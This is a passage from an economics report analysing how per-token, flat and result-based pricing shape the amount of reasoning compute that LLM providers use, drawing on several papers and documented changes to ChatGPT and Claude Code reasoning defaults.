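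The bound is less useful with softmax users because the term f(β) is negative, so user mistakes weaken the bound even when they increase the actual loss. In the three-provider market, when β is 100, the bound is about 1.03 and the true price of anarchy is 1.07. When β is 20, the formula gives a negative number, although the price of anarchy is 1.12. The approximation is also unreliable at this value of β because the terms it leaves out are no longer small.

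Theorem 4 converts a known gap between W* and W† into a minimum welfare loss when users choose reliably. It does not prove that every market loses welfare. If the leading provider uses the best level, the fraction is zero. The fraction can also be negative, because the provider that leads when every provider uses its own best level may not lead at equilibrium.

The price of anarchy also leaves out the welfare lost when users choose the wrong provider. Suppose one provider sells an answer worth $1.00 that costs 40 cents to generate, another sells an answer worth 65 cents that costs eight cents, and each has only one compute level. If each charges 25% above cost, users come out 50 cents ahead with the first provider and 55 cents ahead with the second, so they buy from the second. Welfare is then 57 cents, but it would be 60 cents if they bought from the first. The price of anarchy is still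 1, because no change in compute levels could improve the outcome. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that welfare also depends on prices and on how users choose, and that their measure takes both as given.

### Three further derivations

The next three derivations are original to this report, but each follows from Artola Velasco and colleagues' model in a few steps.

**(a) The size of the margin does not affect the choice.** If a provider's price is always a fraction m above its cost, then p = (1 + m)c, and its profit per query is

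p − c = p × m/(1 + m)

A provider keeps a fifth of the price as profit with a 25% margin, and about a twenty-first with a 5% margin. Because this fraction is the same at every compute level, the level with the highest revenue also has the highest profit. Given the prices and the quality of the answers, the equilibria are therefore the same for any positive margin m, even if margins differ between providers. An outsider could predict the compute levels without knowing anyone's costs.

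The simulations by Artola Velasco and colleagues fit this result. In one market, providers used majority voting to answer school mathematics problems. For users with a β of 1,000, the equilibrium compute level was 16 attempts per question at margins of 5%, 15% and 25%, and the price and user value were also the same at all three margins. Welfare was slightly lower at the smaller margins, because a smaller margin at the same price means a higher cost.

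If a provider instead widens its margin by charging more, users get less value and may leave. A thin margin does not change which level of compute is most profitable, but it reduces the gain from choosing that level. A provider that would gain only a fraction of a cent per query might not bother to adjust its compute.

**(b) The loss can be very large.** Suppose one provider is both dominant and the best for welfare, uses too much compute, and faces no rival worth buying from. Buying from nobody is worth zero. By the reasoning behind Theorem 2, the provider raises its compute as long as users still get some value, so at equilibrium q is greater than (1 + m)c. The cost is then less than q/(1 + m), and welfare is

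q − c > q × m/(1 + m)

The level that is best for welfare uses less compute, so its quality is at most q. Its cost cannot be negative, so its welfare is also at most q. Dividing q by the lowest possible equilibrium welfare shows that

price of anarchy < (1 + m)/m

which is 5 when the margin is 25%. A market can come close to this limit if a cheap answer is about as good as an expensive one. Say a provider can produce an answer worth $1.00 for one cent, or an equally good answer for 79 cents. At the higher cost it charges 98.75 cents, so users still gain 1.25 cents and buy. Welfare falls from 99 cents to 21, a price of anarchy of 4.7.

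The limit rises as margins shrink, from 2 when the price is double the cost to 21 with a 5% margin. With a thin margin, nearly everything users pay goes towards generating the answer, so the cost can reach almost the answer's full value before users stop buying. Waste can therefore be high even when profits are low.

A decent rival lowers this limit sharply. If the best rival offer is worth v to users, the same steps give a limit of (1 + m)/(m + v/q). With a 25% margin and a best rival offer worth half of q, the price of anarchy is below 1.67.

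**(c) Providers can also use too little compute.** Consider a dominant provider and one rival, again with 25% margins:

| Offer | Output quality | Generation cost | Price | User value | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, low | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.05 | $0.80 |
| Dominant, high | $1.22 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.72 | $0.10 | $0.82 |
| Rival, low | $0.88 | $0.12 | $0.15 | $0.73 | $0.03 | $0.76 |
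| Rival, high | $0.90 | $0.80 | $1.00 | −$0.10 | $0.20 | $0.10 |

The dominant provider's high level is best for welfare and would earn the provider twice as much profit. But it is worth only 72 cents to users, and the rival can offer them 73. The dominant provider therefore has to use its low level, so welfare is 80 cents instead of 82 and the price of anarchy is 1.025. This time competition causes the loss, because the dominant provider could use its high level if the rival used only its own high level.

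The extra compute costs 20 cents and adds 22 cents of quality, but users pay 25 cents for it because of the provider's margin. User value is welfare minus the provider's profit, and profit rises with compute, so the compute level users like best is never higher than the level that maximizes welfare. It can be lower, and then strong competition pushes the provider below the welfare-maximizing level.

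If the dominant provider's best level of compute for welfare beats its rivals' best offer, the provider uses at least that much compute, and often more. Otherwise, it may use too little. When it does, the welfare it could add by moving up to its best level is always less than the extra profit it would make there, which is five cents per query in this example.

The bound in Theorem 4 does not capture this loss. If both providers used the level that is best for welfare, users would choose the rival, whose offer is worth one cent more to them, so W* would be 76 cents. That is less than the 80 cents of welfare at equilibrium, and the bound is about 0.95, below the minimum of 1 for any market.

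## The case that informed users and freer pricing correct the problem

Artola Velasco and colleagues assume that providers choose the compute level and that token prices stay fixed. Both assumptions are questionable, because developers can now set an effort level on many reasoning models, and providers can charge differently for tasks that token pricing doesn't suit. If users know what they are buying, either change alone removes the loss in the two-provider example.

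### Users who choose their own compute level

In that example, a user who could choose would ask for Provider 1's low compute level, which raises welfare from $0.80 back to $1.15 and gives the user $1.0875 of that.

User control can instead lead to too little compute, because the user pays the provider's margin on any extra compute. If a point of accuracy is worth between 3.75 and about 4.7 cents, the user buys too little. But the loss is small for a user who buys at all. The price of anarchy then stays below about 1.07, while it can exceed 2 when Provider 1 chooses the compute.

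Gundogan and colleagues work out how much reasoning a user would buy if they could choose any number of tokens. In their model, a single provider announces a price per token and a default number of reasoning tokens. The user then keeps the default, customizes it or leaves. With r reasoning tokens, the chance of a correct answer is

Q(r) = D + A(1 − e^(−br))

where D is the accuracy without reasoning, A is the most that reasoning can add, and b measures how quickly the gains run out. Some letters have different meanings here than in the previous section: p is the price of one token, c is the number of seconds it takes to generate one, and θ is what each second of waiting costs the user. If a correct answer is worth v, one more token adds vAbe^(−br) of value and costs the user p + θc in money and time. The user does best where the two are equal, which gives

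r = (1/b) log(vAb/(p + θc))

If even the first token is worth less than it costs, the user buys no reasoning.

Suppose tokens cost the user $10 per million, waiting costs nothing and a correct answer is worth $1. For hard competition mathematics problems and a model for which A is 0.737 and b is 0.000113, the user would buy about 18,800 reasoning tokens per problem for 19 cents and get the right answer about 65% of the time. A user who valued a correct answer at 10 cents would buy none.

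The efficient number of tokens comes from the same formula, with the provider's cost per token in place of the price. If waiting costs nothing and the margin is 25%, the user's choice falls short by

(1/b) log(1.25) ≈ 0.223/b

tokens. This gap is the same however much the user values a correct answer, provided they buy some reasoning. It is smaller if waiting is costly, since the user already takes the full cost of waiting into account.

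Gundogan and colleagues measured A, b and D for two small open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They forced each model to use set amounts of reasoning and sampled three answers to every question on five benchmarks. Accuracy generally rose with more reasoning, but the gains shrank as reasoning increased. The next table gives the fitted accuracy with no reasoning and with unlimited reasoning, and the shortfall that 0.223/b implies.

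| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B shortfall (tokens) | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek shortfall (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28% to 95% | 84 | 7% to 89% | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 35% to 58% | 850 | 29% to 48% | 1,060 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 4% to 35% | 1,180 | 3% to 26% | 1,580 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0% to 74% | 1,970 | 0% to 31% | 890 |
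| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% to 60% | 2,410 | 1% to 27% | 1,150 |

The shortfall is largest where accuracy rises slowly as tokens increase. Qwen3-8B gets half of its possible accuracy gain from about 260 tokens on GSM8K, but needs about 6,100 on AIME 2025.

A large shortfall in tokens can cause only a small loss of welfare. In the $10-per-million example, which uses Qwen3-8B's figures for AIME 2025, the user buys 1,970 tokens too few. Those tokens would add 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, worth 1.8 cents, and cost 1.6 cents to generate. The welfare loss is therefore a fifth of a cent, or under half a percent of the best achievable welfare. If the price were double the cost, the shortfall would be about 6,100 tokens and the loss about 2.4%. User control therefore works well at thin margins but becomes less effective as margins widen.

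### When a default changes the outcome

Users also have to use the control they have. Gundogan and colleagues add a convenience benefit, δ, which the user gets only by keeping the default. It represents the trouble of choosing and people's tendency to stay with a preset option. They cite research on retirement saving, including Madrian and Shea's 2001 study, which found that many automatically enrolled employees stayed at the preset contribution rate.

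If δ is zero, the user accepts a default only if it matches what they would have chosen, so the default has no effect. If δ is positive, the user accepts a range of defaults around their own choice, and a provider that profits from every extra token sets the default at the top of that range.

Gundogan and colleagues simulated this with assumed values for costs and preferences. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they set δ at 2% of the value of a correct answer. At the provider's most profitable price, their formulas imply that the user would choose about 1,800 tokens but accept a default of about 4,200. The provider's best default was higher than the user's own choice on all five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond and HMMT 2025, users choosing for themselves would have bought no reasoning.

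A small δ has a large effect because a user loses very little by moving slightly away from their best choice. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from that choice, so the excess a user will tolerate grows with the square root of δ. If δ falls to a hundredth of its original value, the excess falls only to about a tenth.

The extra tokens are not always wasted. In the AIME 2025 simulation, the price is two and a half times the cost per token, so users who choose for themselves buy far too few tokens. The combined payoff of user and provider would be highest at about 6,000 tokens, and the default brings the user closer to that number. With a thinner margin, a default can overshoot the efficient number, which is about 20,700 tokens in the $10-per-million example. There, a δ of a tenth of a cent would let the provider raise usage from 18,800 tokens to 20,100, but a δ of one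 cent would let it raise usage to 23,300.

On this account, a default can never cost a user more than δ, because a user who would lose more than that would change the setting. δ is very small for a large customer. A developer who sends a million similar queries only has to set the effort level in the code once. If that takes $50 worth of work, δ is 0.005 cents per query, and the developer would tolerate an excess of only about 300 tokens in the same example. Someone using a chat app has more reason to leave the default alone, since they may have to reconsider the setting for each new question.

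But people also keep defaults because they do not know that another setting would suit them better, and their losses can then be much larger than the trouble of changing it. Gundogan and colleagues assume that the user knows A, b and D for the task. A real customer would have to learn them by testing the model at several levels on questions with known answers, and repeat the tests when the model changed. They also assume that the user buys an exact number of tokens, whereas a real effort setting only influences the number. These problems are worst for small customers with varied tasks, who gain the least from careful testing.

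### Charging for the answer instead of the tokens

A provider that can change its prices may have no reason to waste compute, even if it still controls the compute level. Suppose Provider 1 switches from per-token billing to a flat price of $1.02 per answer for this task. At the low compute level, its answer is worth $1.40 to the user, which leaves the user 38 cents after paying. Provider 2's best offer would leave the user 37.5 cents, so the user still buys from Provider 1. Provider 1 now earns 77 cents per query instead of 25 cents. At the high level it could charge about $1.42, but it would earn only 42 cents.

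The same logic holds in any market where users are alike and can see quality. If a rival's best offer is worth V to users, a provider whose answer is worth q and costs c to produce can charge almost q − V when its offer is better, for a profit of almost q − V − c. The provider's own compute doesn't affect V, so the most profitable compute level is the one that maximizes q − c, which also maximizes welfare. Under per-token pricing, the most profitable level can differ from the one that maximizes welfare, because the provider can collect more money only by generating more tokens.

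The next table compares ways of running the two-provider market. In the last row, Provider 2 can also set its prices freely, and it cuts the price of its low level to 50 cents, the cost of providing it.

| Arrangement | Level used | Price | User value | Provider 1's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token price, provider chooses level | high | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Per-token price, user chooses level | low | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
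| Flat price | low | $1.02 | $0.38 | $0.77 | $1.15 |
| Flat price, rival sells at cost | low | $0.89 | $0.51 | $0.64 | $1.15 |

The flat price recovers all 35 cents of lost welfare, but it leaves the user 17 cents worse off than the wasteful arrangement did, while Provider 1 gains 52 cents. Even when the rival sells at cost, the user gets slightly less than before. A user might therefore reasonably prefer a market that wastes compute to an efficient one that charges nearly as much as the answer is worth. Users do far better if they can choose the compute level themselves, though Provider 1 then does far worse.

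How much users keep under free pricing depends on how strong competition is. Du offers rough evidence that competition has grown. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 in a monopoly, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, it charged 55 cents per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. But Du also found no steady decline in the prices of flagship models, and market-wide figures do not measure how good the second-best offer is on a particular task.

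Flat prices also work less well if users differ. Suppose two-thirds of the queries come from users who value a point of accuracy at two cents, and the rest from users who value it at one cent. An answer from Provider 1's low level is worth only 70 cents to the second group. Provider 1 could charge everyone 69 cents and earn 44 cents on every query. It earns more by charging $1.02, which brings in 77 cents on two-thirds of the queries, or about 51 cents per query overall. The other third then go unanswered, although each answer would have been worth 45 cents more than it cost to produce. The price of anarchy is about 1.20. It would be about 1.72 under per-token prices with the provider in control, which would also exclude the second group and would waste compute on the first.

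Users must also be able to judge quality. Suppose Provider 1 had a compute level that cost five cents and was right 40% of the time. If users could not tell these answers from better ones, Provider 1 could sell them for $1.02 and earn 97 cents on each. Under a flat price, a provider keeps whatever it saves on compute, so it has an incentive to use too little instead of too much.

### Menus for users who differ

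A provider can deal with differences between users by offering several plans and letting users pick. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable menu of plans for a single seller that does not know what each user's tasks are worth. Each plan combines an upfront fee with prices for input tokens, output tokens and the tokens used to adapt the model to the user's data. The user then decides how many tokens to use on each task.

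Users in this model can differ in the value of each of their tasks, but a single index can rank them under the assumed relationship between tokens and quality. Users with a higher index pay a larger upfront fee and a smaller markup on each token. The fee lets the seller profit from its most valuable customers without discouraging them from using tokens.

Bergemann and colleagues give a numerical example in which users' values and numbers of tasks are spread evenly between zero and one. Their formulas imply the following:

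| Value index | Token price as a multiple of cost | What the user buys |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | no plan worth buying | nothing |
| 1/2 | 2 | a quarter of the efficient number of input and output tokens |
| 1 | 1 | the efficient number |

About 56% of the potential users fall below one-third and buy nothing, although in an efficient market every user with a valuable task would get some tokens. That share depends heavily on the assumed spread of values, which includes many users with little to gain. More generally, a seller makes its cheaper plans less attractive than they could be so that users with valuable tasks do not switch to them. Charging every user exactly what each token costs would be efficient, but it would leave the seller with no profit.

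This menu removes the provider's reason to oversupply compute to users with the highest index, because their tokens sell at cost and the provider makes no profit on extra ones. Users with a lower index pay more than cost, so the provider would gain from longer answers if it controlled the compute level. In the model, the provider does not control it, and these users buy too few tokens.

In the March 2026 revision of Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), the best contracts are plans in which the buyer commits to a budget and spends it on tokens priced at cost. A longer answer within the budget then earns the provider no immediate profit, though it uses up the budget sooner and might push the buyer towards a larger plan. The economists also find that competition from open-source models changes how much compute each user gets and how many users buy.

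A provider can also charge for speed. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, model a seller with a fast, expensive tier and a slow, cheap one. Impatient users choose the first and patient users the second, so the seller does not need to identify them in advance. Users sorted themselves this way in 83% of the 105 configurations tested, which used figures for clusters of two kinds of Nvidia chip. Where hardware was a large part of the value of a request, two tiers earned the seller 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier. These profit figures do not show whether users gained, but a fast tier lets a provider charge some users more without generating extra tokens.

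### Whether scarce chips remove the incentive

Artola Velasco and colleagues assume no limit on how many queries a provider can serve. When a provider's chips are full, a long answer takes time that it could have sold to someone else. Per-token prices weaken this reason to keep answers short, because the next customer pays the same price for a token.

Suppose Provider 1 has enough chips for $100 worth of generation per hour. It can produce 400 answers at its low level, earning 6.25 cents of profit on each, or 100 answers at its high level, earning 25 cents on each. Either way, it earns $25 an hour when its chips are fully used, because its margin is a fixed percentage. A shortage of chips therefore removes the provider's reason to prefer the high level without giving it a reason to prefer the low one.

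It does even that only if enough queries arrive to fill the chips at the low level. If 200 users arrive each hour, serving them all at the low level uses half the chips and earns $12.50. Provider 1 could earn $25 by giving 100 users the high level and turning the rest away, or by serving everyone and giving a third of them the high level. A provider with a queue of waiting customers may therefore still be overusing compute, because its own long answers may be causing the queue.

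Choosing the wrong compute level also loses more welfare when chips are scarce. With 400 queries waiting, the low level produces $460 of welfare an hour and the high level only $80, because the high level leaves 300 users without an answer. Provider 1 earns the same profit at both levels, so it could not see the difference in its accounts.

Scarce chips and freer pricing together give a provider a strong incentive to keep answers short, and most of that incentive comes from pricing. Provider 1 would earn $308 an hour by offering the low compute level at a flat $1.02, but only $42 an hour by offering the high level at $1.42.

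Gundogan and colleagues include a version of the capacity argument. Their provider handles one request at a time, rejects any that arrive in the meantime, and bears a cost for every second its hardware is busy. An extra token is profitable only if its price exceeds the cost of generating it plus the cost of the time it takes. If other customers are always waiting and pay the same price per token, the cost of that time equals the margin they would have brought in, so a longer answer adds no profit. In the AIME 2025 simulation, the time cost would have to be about 8.3 per second for longer answers to add no profit. Gundogan and colleagues assumed 5, so longer answers remained profitable.

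Congestion may also restrain providers by driving users to faster rivals. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2026) models users who weigh a provider's token price, delay, congestion and perceived value. It defines congestion as the number of tokens users send to a provider divided by the provider's capacity. When fitted to traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many providers' models, the model explains about 90% of the variation in where users send their queries. If users react to congestion, a provider that lengthens its answers at busy times risks losing customers who did not request the extra reasoning. However, Guo and colleagues take the number of tokens each user needs as given, so they do not test how users respond when a provider makes answers longer.

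Chip scarcity also restrains a provider less over time, because it can buy or rent more chips. Once it has enough capacity to serve every query, the cost of the new chips becomes part of the generation cost, and the provider again earns a margin on every extra token it sells.

### Why price lists may not adjust

The flat price of $1.02 suits one task and one rival. Provider 1 would have to charge about 3.3 times its current token price to collect the same amount through per-token billing. If it also charged that token price for programming, where it might have close competitors, it would lose programming customers.

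Under their standard price lists, providers charge the same per token whatever the task. If a provider charged more for medical diagnosis than for email sorting, customers would have a reason to disguise the first as the second. Bergemann and colleagues compare a seller that can control how many tokens go to each task with one that can only sell tokens for the user to spend freely. In their numerical example, the second seller earns about 10% less. This modest loss may help explain why providers use simple price lists. McDougall and Sankaralingam offer another reason. In their model, the cost of serving a customer rises in proportion to the number of tasks, so the most profitable price per task does not depend on volume.

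The 10% figure assumes that users decide how to spend their tokens. A provider that controls the compute level cannot raise its token price for diagnosis alone, but it can use more tokens on diagnosis. Users then pay more for diagnosis, as they would at a higher token price, but the provider spends most of the extra revenue on generating the extra tokens.

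## The case that the danger is too little effort, and that results should be paid for

Under per-token prices, a provider earns more revenue by using more compute. Under a flat fee, such as a monthly subscription, extra compute raises the provider's costs but not its revenue, so the provider has an incentive to use less. Researchers who study contracts concentrate on the danger that providers will put in too little effort. Users can't insist on more work if they can't see how much went into an answer. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and their usual remedy is to pay for results.

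### Hidden effort under a flat fee

Suppose a point of accuracy is worth five cents. Provider 1's high compute level is then best for the provider and the user together, with welfare of $3.50 per query compared with $3.25 at the low level. If Provider 1 charges a flat $1.25 per query, it earns 25 cents at the high level and $1.00 at the low level, so it chooses the low level. The user then gets $2.25 of value after paying, instead of $3.25. Even a user who guessed that Provider 1 was using the low level would stay, because Provider 2's best offer is worth only $1.875. The price of anarchy is 3.50/3.25, or about 1.08.

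Raising the fee would not stop a provider from preferring its cheaper model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that if payment depends only on how long the service lasts, the provider's revenue is the same whichever model it uses, so it always earns more from the cheaper one.

In the previous section, a flat price led Provider 1 to choose the right level of effort because users could see the quality of its answers. When effort is hidden, a flat price no longer ensures this, and the provider itself can bear the loss. If Provider 1 could prove that it ran the high level, it could charge just under $2.625 and earn almost $1.625. A user who expects the low level will pay at most $1.625, which leaves a profit of $1.375. The 25-cent difference in profit equals the lost welfare, so an honest provider has a reason to want customers to be able to verify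 its effort.

Repeat business also gives a provider some reason to put in more effort. But at a flat price of $1.25, the provider earns four times as much per query at the low level, so the high level is more profitable only if it makes customers stay for more than four times as many queries.

Per-token billing has a version of the same problem. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out that the price per token is fixed in advance, while the cost of a token depends on which model generates it. They imagine a healthcare company that pays for the most advanced model to summarize medical notes. The seller sends some requests to a cheaper model, and the company blames any poor summaries on the randomness of text generation.

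This is compatible with the argument of Artola Velasco and colleagues. A provider paid by the token gains from generating more tokens and from making each one cheaper to produce, so a user could overpay for a long answer from a weak model. Sreenivas and Larson, whose work on contracts appears below, list wordiness, overthinking and secret use of cheaper models as temptations for providers under the same billing method.

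### Changes that providers have documented

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of lowering the default amount of reasoning in their products. OpenAI added a control for thinking time to ChatGPT in September 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control*, the new default was called Standard, and the old default for Plus subscribers became a slower option called Extended. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the later ChatGPT changes in the table. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the changes to Claude Code, a programming assistant.

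| Date | Product | Change | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | ChatGPT, Free and Go plans | no more automatic switching to a reasoning model | "to maximize choice" |
| January 10, 2026 | ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 Thinking | less thinking time at Standard and Light, and by mistake at Extended | users prefer faster responses |
| February 3, 2026 | ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 Thinking | another small cut at Standard | testing |
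| February 4, 2026 | ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 Thinking | Extended restored | correcting the mistake |
| March 4, 2026 | Claude Code | default effort lowered from high to medium | very long waits at high effort |
| April 7, 2026 | Claude Code | default effort returned to high | users preferred more intelligence by default |

Anthropic's account is the most detailed. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and it let subscribers do more before they reached their usage limits. Anthropic announced the change to medium effort in a message in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed at medium. After more complaints, it reversed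 the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

Two other changes hurt Claude Code in the same period. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to keep messages short lowered scores by 3% on one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. If the company that runs the model can miss a drop in quality, a customer who sees only the answers will often miss one too.

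*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) treats the Claude Code episode as preliminary evidence that AI systems act to maximize their providers' profits, since shorter reasoning costs less to run. The paper gives no figures for cost or profit, and Anthropic gives a different reason for the shorter reasoning. Some of the saved compute may also have gone to subscribers, whose usage limits lasted longer.

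All the reductions affected products that people use for free or by subscription, where the flat-fee argument predicts less compute. Anthropic states that its API was not affected. But a company that wanted faster answers would have made the same changes, so these records are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The effort was also not fully hidden, since Anthropic told users about the new default and let them change it.

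A provider can also change the model and the effort level together. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI told customers that some presets in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, might now use GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. A user who knew only the effort level could not tell whether the new setting used more compute or less.

### Paying by the point

A user who cannot observe effort can tie payment to the quality of the answers instead. The table shows what Provider 1 would do under different payment rules when a point of accuracy is worth five cents.

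| Payment to Provider 1 | Profit at low / high | Level chosen | User value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, with a 25% margin | $0.0625 / $0.25 | high | $3.25 | $3.50 |
| Flat $1.25 | $1.00 / $0.25 | low | $2.25 | $3.25 |
| 3 cents per point | $1.85 / $1.70 | low | $1.40 | $3.25 |
| 5 cents per point | $3.25 / $3.50 | high | $0 | $3.50 |
| 5 cents per point, minus a $3.25 fee | $0 / $0.25 | high | $3.25 | $3.50 |

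At five cents per point, Provider 1 receives the full value of its answers and pays their full cost, so its profit equals social welfare and it picks the right level. Paying what a point is worth also works when more compute is wasteful. If a point is worth two cents and the user pays that much, Provider 1 earns $1.15 at the low level and 80 cents at the high one, so it correctly chooses the low level. Under per-token pricing, it chooses the high level in both cases.

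However, full payment leaves the user with nothing. To share in the gains, the user has to charge Provider 1 a fixed fee for the right to serve them. The fee does not depend on the compute level, so it does not affect how much compute Provider 1 chooses. A fee of $3.25 divides the gains the same way honest per-token billing does. The fee must be at least $1.875, because the user could get that much value from Provider 2.

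Lowering the rate per point weakens the incentive, though it may seem a simpler way to share the gains. At three cents a point, Provider 1 collects only 60 cents for the 20 extra points of accuracy, which cost it 75 cents to produce. It profits from the high level only if the rate is above 3.75 cents, or 75% of what a point is worth.

### What it costs to reward the better model

Contract theorists generally assume that money flows only from the user to the provider, because a provider that paid its customers would be unusual. The user then has to find the cheapest set of payments that makes the better model worth running for the provider. Saig and colleagues worked out this problem for generated text in 2024. In their setup, the provider privately picks one of several text generators, an automatic evaluator scores the answer, and the user pays the amount both sides agreed in advance for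 that score.

With two models and a pass/fail score, the calculation is short. Let b be the extra cost of the better model, P the chance that its answer passes, and Q the chance that the cheaper model's answer passes. If the user pays B for a pass and nothing for a fail, the better model earns the provider an extra B(P − Q), which must cover b. So

B = b/(P − Q)

and the expected payment for the better model is PB = b/(1 − Q/P).

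For Provider 1, b is 75 cents, P is 0.9 and Q is 0.7. The user must pay $3.75 for each right answer, which averages $3.375 per query, although each query costs the provider only $1.00. That leaves the user $1.125. At the low level, the user could cover the provider's cost by paying about 36 cents per right answer, and would keep nearly all of that level's $3.25 of welfare. A user who set the terms would therefore choose the low level, even though the high level is better for the two sides combined. Most of the expected payment at the high level is profit that the provider could also have earned at the low level, which still passes 70% of the time.

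Deciding whether to pay resembles a hypothesis test of which model wrote the answer, with Q as the false positive rate and P as the true positive rate. The main theorem of Saig and colleagues' 2024 paper is that the best contracts correspond to the best such tests, including when the contract must deter the provider from using any of several cheaper models. The harder the models are to tell apart, the more the user has to pay. The user does not need to know the provider's exact costs, only an upper limit on b, and in the paper's experiments, using this limit instead raised the payments only slightly.

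They also tested the idea on existing benchmark results. For programming tasks, the expected payment depended on the ratio between the models' success rates, not on the difficulty of the task. Under the formula, if the better model passes twice as often as the cheaper one, the expected payment is 2b, whether the pass rates are 90% and 45% or 20% and 10%. For conversations scored by another language model, the best scheme in which payment never falls as the score rises paid nothing for a poor answer, a fixed amount for an ordinary one and a bonus for an exceptional one.

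Judging many answers at once can reduce the cost sharply. Suppose the user pays Provider 1 a lump sum of $100.10 for 100 queries, but only if at least 80 answers are right. Provider 1 would pass this test 99.9% of the time at the high level and 1.7% of the time at the low level. It would about break even at the high level and lose over $23 at the low one, and the user would pay about $1.00 per query instead of $3.375. But a single cut-off encourages a provider to do just enough to pass. If Provider 1 used the high level on 75 of the queries and the low level on the rest, it would still pass about 94% of the time and could expect a profit of about $13.

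### Choosing a model and a token budget together

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the provider make two hidden choices, which model to run and how many tokens to spend. Their user pays a share α of the value of the result. Accuracy follows the same kind of flattening curve that Gundogan and colleagues used, except that reasoning models first spend some tokens before it rises above zero. Beyond those, if M is the highest accuracy a model can reach, k measures how quickly it gets there and a token costs c, measured in points of accuracy, the provider does best with

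x = (1/k) log(αMk/c)

tokens. A larger share buys more reasoning, but each further increase in the share adds less. At some share the provider also switches to the dearer model, and the number of tokens then jumps.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. They then had a simple learning program choose models and token budgets by trial and error, to see whether it switched where the theory predicts.

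| Models | Benchmark | Predicted share for switching | Learned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | MATH | 36.7% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | MATH | 25.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5B and 7B | MMLU-Pro | 30.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 33.9% | 28.6% |

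The researchers set the token costs themselves, mostly at levels where a switch would occur, so these shares are not estimates for a real market. But they show how abruptly quality can change. For the two Llama models on MATH, the fitted figures imply that a provider that receives just under 36.7% of the value runs the smaller model for about 700 tokens and gets 47% of the problems right. Just above that share, it runs the larger model for about 590 tokens and gets 70% right. Anyone judging effort by the token count would wrongly conclude that the provider had started to do less.

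In this case, the user does best by paying the provider the share at which the switch happens. By the same figures, the user keeps about three-quarters of the welfare and the provider gets the rest, and the total is about 5% below the best achievable. This loss occurs because a provider that receives only part of the value stops reasoning too early. A larger share would reduce the loss but leave the user with less.

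Sometimes the more expensive model is not worth its cost, and then the provider will not run it for any share of the result's value up to 100%. By Sreenivas and Larson's figures for MATH, a provider would have to receive 133% of the value before switching from a Llama model to a more accurate DeepSeek model. The learning program always chose the Llama model, which was also the efficient choice. Unlike per-token pricing, payment based on results gives the provider no reason to spend more on compute than the results are worth.

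### Inspections, and customers who leave

So far we have assumed that the user learns the quality of every answer for free. In practice, checking an answer can cost more than generating it. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) let the user look at a cheap signal first and then decide whether to pay for a proper inspection.

They tested this with 805 questions and three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that a winning answer was worth $2. Under the best contract, the user inspects only the short answers and pays 47 cents for each one that wins. The user pays three cents for each long answer without inspecting it. This contract makes GPT-4o the most profitable model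 for the provider and gives the user $1.00 of value per answer, 14% more than the best contract that does not adapt.

The calculation assumes that the payment terms don't affect how long each model's answers are. But a provider that knew the terms could pad a bad short answer past 250 characters and collect three cents instead of nothing.

A second experiment used 500 software repairs and six OpenAI models, with the option of running more tests after a small first batch. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to run more after a perfect first result. As the cost rose, it became better to run more only after a complete failure, and eventually to run no more at all.

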